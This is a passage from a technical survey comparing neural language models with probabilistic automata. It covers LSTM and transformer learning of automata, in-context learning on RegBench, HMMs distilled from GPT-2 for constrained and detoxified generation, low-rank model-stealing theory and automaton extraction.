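The symbol frequencies in the corpus no longer match the automaton's. With fifty c's in 500 strings, a c follows about 5% of the prefixes that lead to state 1, although its true probability is 0.1%. A network trained in the usual way would learn the wrong value. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues avoid this by training each network on the automaton's full next-token distribution at every position instead of on the symbol that came next. They chose this loss because it makes better use of the data, but it also gives their networks more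 information than the strings alone contain.

### What the intervention changed

Three experiments compared the intervention with ordinary sampling, using trained LSTMs and transformers with about 128,000 parameters each.

The experiment on the automaton with the parity strings used 80 sets of weights for the intervention and 200 for ordinary sampling, with 500 strings per corpus. Ten networks of each kind were trained on every corpus and the best kept. As the number of parity examples grew, the LSTM's error in the state for an odd count fell to about a tenth of the transformer's error, which stopped falling. This supports the view that the transformer's problem is parity itself and not a lack of examples, at least for transformers of this size.

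For random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, sampling with and without the intervention gave opposite trends when the symbol was rare. The comparison used 952 such structures, with the intervention applied to 97 of them. With the intervention, the error on a symbol fell steadily as the symbol became more frequent. With ordinary sampling, the error first rose, peaked at about 250 occurrences, and then fell. The initial rise occurred because automata that naturally generate a symbol so rarely are easier to learn, not because seeing a rare symbol more often makes it harder to learn.

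The difference persisted when they fixed one random structure with 40 states and varied only the weights. They used 400 sets of weights for ordinary sampling but only ten for the intervention, which controlled how many of the 2,000 strings visited a given state. At three of the eight states they plotted, the two methods' estimates of the error when visits were rare differed by a factor of about ten or more, while at another the curves ran nearly parallel. The hardest state differed between the LSTM and the transformer.

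These results cast some doubt on studies that only compare different automata, including the two earlier ones. The 2024 regression controls for the measured properties but cannot control for unmeasured ones. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues do not present their curves as a thorough study of either architecture, since they trained each at only one size and did not tune the settings.

### Learning an automaton from examples in the prompt

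The networks described so far each learned a single automaton during training. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, instead trained networks to learn a new automaton from examples in their input. Each input in their benchmark, RegBench, is a series of strings from one random automaton, and the test automata do not occur in training. The network's weights do not change during the test, so it must infer the distribution from the strings in the input.

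According to *ZeroS* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, the automata have 4 to 12 states and up to 18 symbols, and each input contains 10 to 20 strings. Each state allows one to four symbols, all equally likely.

*ZeroS* scores networks on their most likely next symbol, which is a poor test of their probabilities when several symbols are equally likely. If the automaton makes four symbols equally likely, a network that gives one of them a probability of 1 makes no mistake by this standard, but the total variation distance between its next-symbol distribution and the automaton's is 0.75.

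*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measures this distance directly. It compares an ordinary transformer with a "grown" one, whose depth increases during training, and a "looped" one, which applies the same two layers repeatedly. All three apply twelve layers to each input. Both variants had a lower distance than the ordinary transformer on new automata, and the gap was largest around the fourth string. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a version with larger automata, of up to 20 states and 40 symbols, but trains on only 100 of them.

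Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers did much better than recurrent networks, including LSTMs, in these tests, the reverse of the ranking in the other studies. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ. A network trained on one automaton has to store it in its weights and keep track of the current state, whereas in RegBench a network can look for earlier places in the input where the last few symbols were the same and predict what followed there.

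Transformers seem to predict a new automaton's strings using n-gram statistics from the strings in the input. Their predictions were close to those of a smoothed n-gram model estimated from the same strings, and Akyürek and colleagues found attention heads that appear to look up n-grams in the input. So a transformer can predict the automaton's strings fairly well without reconstructing its states.

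### From automata to human text

The three studies that trained networks on single automata all found that small LSTMs can have an advantage over small transformers. In the 2026 study, this advantage is clearest for parity. The studies share several authors, but they used different network sizes and training methods, so together they are more convincing than any one alone. A high divergence shows only that a network did not learn the distribution from its training data and method. A network of the same size with different weights might represent the distribution well.

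Results on random automata are evidently a poor guide to whether LSTMs or transformers model human language better, since transformers have largely replaced LSTMs for text. The automata have at most 64 symbols, compared with 151,643 tokens for Qwen, and their transitions are random, whereas words in a text are related by grammar, meaning and topic. The networks are also tiny by current standards, and most trained on no more than 20,000 strings.

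These measurements are hard to repeat on text because the source distribution is unknown. Without it, there is no known entropy to subtract and no list of states by which to split the error. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note that their intervention would require approximate labels there for whatever is being counted, such as a grammatical construction.

Researchers can still find a mechanism in networks trained on automaton strings and then test it on text. Akyürek and colleagues built their n-gram lookup into several architectures and trained them on ordinary text. In models with 340 million parameters, the lookup lowered perplexity by up to 1.14 points, or 6.7%.

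## Automata fitted to transformer language models

Researchers who fit an automaton to a transformer usually need it for a calculation that is infeasible with the transformer alone. For example, if a language model must end a sentence with "in the park", choosing each token well requires the probability that the sentence will end this way, which is a sum over exponentially many continuations. Such sums can be computed by matrix multiplication in a hidden Markov model (HMM), which is equivalent to a PFA. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) therefore trained an HMM to imitate GPT2-large and used it to steer GPT2-large towards sentences with given keywords, a method they call GeLaTo.

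At every step, GeLaTo multiplies the transformer's probability for each next token by the HMM's probability that the finished text will meet the constraint if that token comes next. It then rescales the products to sum to 1. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduces GeLaTo's successor, Ctrl-G, which works with any constraint that a deterministic automaton can check. Ctrl-G runs the HMM and this automaton side by side, as in the product automata used to compute distances. Its running time is proportional to n·m·h² for n tokens, an HMM with h states and an automaton with m transitions.

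### Maximum likelihood and KL divergence

Both methods train the HMM by maximum likelihood on text sampled from the transformer. The expected training loss is again KL(T||A), the divergence from the transformer T to the automaton A, plus the entropy of T. This entropy does not depend on A, so minimising the loss minimises the divergence.

With a small sample, the HMM could memorise the strings. GeLaTo avoids this by drawing 200,000 new strings for each of 40 passes, 8 million in total. Its training algorithm, expectation-maximisation, may still stop at a local optimum.

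Forward KL suits the task because if the HMM wrongly assigned probability 0 to satisfying the constraint after some token, the transformer could never generate that token.

The HMM in GeLaTo covers only sequences of up to 32 tokens. Zhang and colleagues pad shorter texts with end symbols and allow only end symbols after the first one. If the transformer's texts can be longer, a divergence measured on the first 32 tokens is a lower bound on the divergence between the full distributions.

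### Sizes and likelihoods

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) later combined a transformer with a hidden Markov model (HMM). In its method, LTLA, GPT-2 processes the prefix, and a small trained layer converts GPT-2's hidden vector into probabilities for the HMM's states. The HMM then models the text that follows the prefix.

| Method | Reference model | HMM states | Sampled strings |
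|---|---|---|---|
| GeLaTo | GPT2-large, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 8 million |
| Ctrl-G | TULU2-7B, fine-tuned | 32,768 | 5 million |
| LTLA | GPT2-large | typically 4,096 | 10 million |

These automata are large. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an HMM with 4,096 states needs about 223 million parameters, nearly all of them for the states' token probabilities. The HMM for TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, has about 2 billion, too many for anyone to understand it by reading its transitions.

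Calculating KL(T||A) requires the average log-probability of the same sampled strings under both models. The GeLaTo experiments track the HMM's log-likelihood on GPT-2's strings during training but don't give GPT-2's log-likelihood on them, and the Ctrl-G paper reports no likelihood for its HMMs. Recording the transformer's log-likelihood would take almost no extra computation, since a transformer computes each token's probability when generating it.

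*Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) reports perplexities for HMMs of the GeLaTo type on CommonGen, a benchmark of short everyday sentences. The original HMM, with 4,096 states, had a perplexity of 9.78. Longer training lowered this to 8.81, and doubling the number of states lowered it further to 8.65. If all three were measured on the same strings, the entropy cancels in their ratios, so longer training reduced the divergence by 0.15 bits per token and doubling the states reduced it by another 0.03.

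The perplexities are hard to interpret without the transformer's perplexity for comparison, and they depend on whether padding is counted. A sentence of twelve tokens requires 13 predictions, and the padding after it adds 0 bits. If the average included all 32 positions, a perplexity of 8.81 would correspond to a perplexity of 212 over those 13 predictions.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues' results give a lower bound on the divergence between standard HMMs and GPT2-large. They tested standard HMMs and LTLA on 10,000 strings from GPT2-large, and LTLA had 10 to 15% lower perplexity on continuations. Because the strings came from GPT2-large, the logarithm of the perplexity ratio estimates the difference between the two models' divergences from it. LTLA's divergence can't be negative, so the standard HMM's must be at least 0.15 to 0.23 bits per token.

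Perplexity fell by 60% for the first token after the prefix, where LTLA benefits most from GPT-2's encoding of the context. The standard HMM's next-token divergence from GPT-2 is therefore at least 1.3 bits at that position. If the gain is similar at all positions, the divergence over a 32-token string is at least 40 bits by the chain rule, and the total variation distance (TV) is probably very close to 1.

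### What an HMM with few states cannot copy

Yidou-Weng and colleagues found that their standard HMM's next-token predictions hardly changed with the prefix. The HMM predicted almost the same next tokens after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" and "game" fit only the first prefix.

In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the continuation depends on the prefix only through the current state. The mutual information between prefix and continuation, which measures how many bits one reveals about the other, is therefore at most log₂ h for an HMM with h states. This is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 15 bits for 32,768.

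The same idea gives a lower bound on the divergence. After any prefix, the HMM's probability for a continuation y is a weighted average of its probabilities from the h states. It is therefore at most the sum of those probabilities, which is h times their plain average R(y). R is a distribution over continuations that ignores the prefix. The HMM thus saves at most log₂ h bits compared with R, while ignoring the prefix costs at least the transformer's mutual information I between prefix and continuation. It follows that

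KL(T||A) ≥ I − log₂ h.

For example, suppose a transformer chooses one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens uniformly at random and then repeats it. The mutual information between the two tokens is 15.6 bits. Neither HMM has enough states to store which token was chosen, so the divergence is at least 3.6 bits with 4,096 states and 0.6 bits with 32,768.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, identify another limit, which concerns the output. An HMM's next-token distribution is a weighted average of its states' distributions, so it can't give a token more probability than the state that favours it most. Each state has a total probability of 1 to distribute. Averaged over the vocabulary, the highest probability that a token can ever get is therefore at most the number of states divided by the number of tokens. This is 8% for 4,096 states and GPT-2's vocabulary,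 and 65% for 32,768 states. (The limit matters less if the text uses only a few thousand common tokens.)

A softmax has no such limit. If the output vectors of all 50,257 tokens lie on a circle, a two-dimensional hidden vector can give any token a probability close to 1 if it points in the same direction as that token's output vector and is long enough.

To test how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues built a "Logit-HMM", which passes the logarithms of the HMM's state probabilities through a linear layer and a softmax. They trained the Logit-HMM, a standard HMM and a two-layer transformer on human text, with 8 to 128 states or hidden dimensions. On the Penn Treebank, a small corpus, the Logit-HMM performed about as well as the transformer. On a larger sample of Wikipedia text, it performed much better than the standard HMM but worse than the transformer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that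 the remaining difference comes from how the models use context, since attention can select different earlier tokens for each input. However, a Logit-HMM is not a weighted automaton, so it doesn't allow the exact calculations that make HMMs useful for steering.

Adding states helps, but the transition matrix grows with the square of their number. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) replaces this matrix with a product of sparse ones, which reduces the work per token from h² to 2h^1.5 operations for h states. On text8, a character-level corpus with 27 symbols, this allowed 524,288 states instead of 32,768 and lowered the bits per character from 1.69 to 1.57. On news text with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, perplexity fell from 320.8 to 190.3, or by 0.75 bits per token. These HMMs were fitted to human text, not to a transformer, so the results show only that larger HMMs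 fit that text better.

### Low rank in probabilities and in logits

Maximum likelihood training is not guaranteed to find the best HMM. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, give an efficient algorithm for learning any language model whose distribution has low rank, a class that includes HMMs with few states. The algorithm uses conditional queries, in which the learner chooses a prefix and the model returns random continuations. Sampling from a language model with a prompt provides the same kind of access.

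Low rank means that the distribution of continuations after any prefix is a linear combination of the distributions after the same few prefixes. The algorithm looks for a barycentric spanner, a set of prefixes whose distributions can be combined to produce all the others with coefficients between −1 and 1. Small coefficients prevent estimation errors from growing when the algorithm combines the distributions.

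The two-state PFA from the first section has rank 2. For prefixes of up to three letters, the empty prefix and abb form a barycentric spanner. The distribution after ab, for example, is 1/6 times the one after the empty prefix plus 5/6 times the one after abb. The stopping probabilities confirm this, since 1/6 · 1/4 + 5/6 · 9/20 = 5/12.

Liu and Moitra describe their setting as a simple, mathematically tractable way to study the theft of language models. Their result does not imply that a real transformer has low rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) argues that modern models have much more structure in their logits, the scores that go into the softmax, than in their probabilities. It defines a model's logit rank as the rank of certain matrices of logits, after subtracting the average logit from each prediction, and discusses the empirical observation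 that this rank is low in modern models.

A model with low logit rank is essentially equivalent to an input-switched affine network, a recurrent network that updates its hidden vector by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a bias vector, both of which depend only on the current token. A WFA updates its state weights in the same way but without the bias, which an extra coordinate in the hidden vector can absorb. Unlike a WFA, the network turns its vector into logits and applies a softmax.

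A low logit rank doesn't imply that a small WFA is close to the transformer. One example is a model over the single letter a in which, after n letters, the logit is 0 for another a and n for stopping. The network needs only one hidden number, which grows by 1 at each step. But the probability of a^n falls roughly as e^(−n²/2), and a WFA's values cannot shrink that fast without becoming exactly 0, so no WFA of any size computes this distribution.

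A small input-switched affine network would be close to the transformer if it approximated the transformer's logits well after every prefix. If each logit is off by at most ε, each log-probability is off by at most 2ε, and the next-token divergence is at most 2ε nats. For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.03 bits per token. An approximation that is good only on average gives no such bound after rare prefixes.

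### Learning a PDFA from GPT-2 by queries

A small PDFA is easier to understand than an HMM with thousands of states, but it can hardly imitate a whole transformer. Carrasco and colleagues make the problem much smaller by restricting what GPT-2 can generate when they learn PDFAs from it. For example, there are about 10^14 prefixes of up to three tokens from GPT-2's full vocabulary, but only 1,111 from the ten digits.

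Carrasco and colleagues' algorithm, like that of Weiss and colleagues, queries the model for next-token distributions and groups prefixes into states. The restriction on GPT-2's output complicates this grouping because it gives many tokens probability 0. GPT-2 still returns a next-token distribution after a forbidden token, but the restricted model never generates a prefix that contains one. If the algorithm compared these distributions too, it could put two prefixes in different states because of a difference that never affects the output. Carrasco and colleagues therefore define an equivalence between prefixes that takes the zeros into account, and the PDFA they learn has no transitions with probability 0.

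GPT-2's tokenizer splits "frisbee" into the tokens "fr", "is" and "bee", but GPT-2 could also produce the word from other tokens, such as single letters. The probability of a piece of text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the token strings that spell it, so fitting an automaton to GPT-2's distribution over strings of tokens is a different problem from fitting one to its distribution over strings of letters.

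Even a perfect PDFA for the restricted model gives little information about GPT-2's overall distribution. If GPT-2 writes three digits after some prompt with probability one in a million, and the restricted model always does so, the TV distance between the two is at least 0.999999. The PDFA can still be used to find which digits are most probable under GPT-2 when the next symbol must be a digit.

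### The TAYSIR competition

The organisers of the 2023 TAYSIR competition asked participants to extract simple models from trained recurrent networks and transformers. The networks were string classifiers in one track and language models, treated as string distributions, in the other. The organisers judged entries on simplicity and on how well they approximated the original network. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe the winning method, which learns an automaton from a network's outputs on queried strings and uses testing to look for differences between the two.

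The choice of error measure matters a great deal in such a competition because most strings have tiny probabilities. Mean squared error, for instance, would be nearly uninformative. Suppose the network is the one-letter model P and the test string is a^20, which has probability 4.8 · 10^−7. Model Q assigns it 1.0 · 10^−4, about 210 times too much, but its squared error is only 10^−8. An entry that assigns 0 to every string has a squared error of 2.3 · 10^−13, which is better than Q's by a factor of over 40,000, even though its values don't form a distribution.

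Multiplying all errors by a large constant makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the ranking. If the test set contains a few short, likely strings, they determine the result. With ordinary text, every string may be so unlikely that all reasonable entries score almost 0. Comparing log-probabilities avoids this problem.

### Useful for steering but far from the transformer

GeLaTo and Ctrl-G satisfied the keyword constraints in 100% of the test cases on CommonGen. This follows from the steering rule, which gives probability 0 to any token that would make the constraint impossible to meet. The score is therefore not evidence that the HMM is close to the transformer, since even a very inaccurate HMM would guarantee the same result as long as its zero probabilities were in the right places.

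The HMM's other probabilities affect how natural the text is. If all of them are set to 1, the constraint has no effect on the transformer's text until it rules out some next tokens. In the Ctrl-G paper's example, the sentence then breaks off and "in the park" follows abruptly, whereas using the HMM's probabilities gives "A man and a woman are walking in the park". In the GeLaTo experiments, BLEU, a score for overlap with sentences written by people, rose during training along with the HMM's likelihood, which suggests that a closer HMM helps.

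However, many of the HMM's errors don't affect steering. If it underestimates the chance of meeting the constraint by a factor of a thousand after every possible next token, rescaling removes the error. The transformer also supplies the next-token probabilities, so the HMM doesn't have to predict which words sound right.

In a 2024 human evaluation, 92% of story continuations from TULU2-7B with an HMM met the constraints and received a quality rating above 3 out of 5, compared with 56% of those from GPT-4. GPT-4's average quality rating was higher, 4.40 against 4.08, but it met the constraints only 57% of the time.

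The clearest evidence that a standard HMM can be far from GPT-2 as a distribution and still steer it well comes from experiments on toxic language. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses a distilled HMM to steer a model by properties such as style or safety, which have no exact logical definition. In the comparison by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, this method reduced GPT-2's average maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.163. LTLA, which predicts next tokens much better than the standard HMM, reduced it only slightly further, to 0.152.

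HMMs used for steering can also be heavily compressed. *Norm-Q* (2025) stores their weights in as few as two or three bits each and reports compression of over 99.9% while balancing constraint satisfaction against text quality. Going from 32 bits to 3 reduces storage by only 91%, so presumably most of the weights are 0 and take up almost no space. KL(T||A) is infinite if these zeros rule out any string that the transformer can generate.
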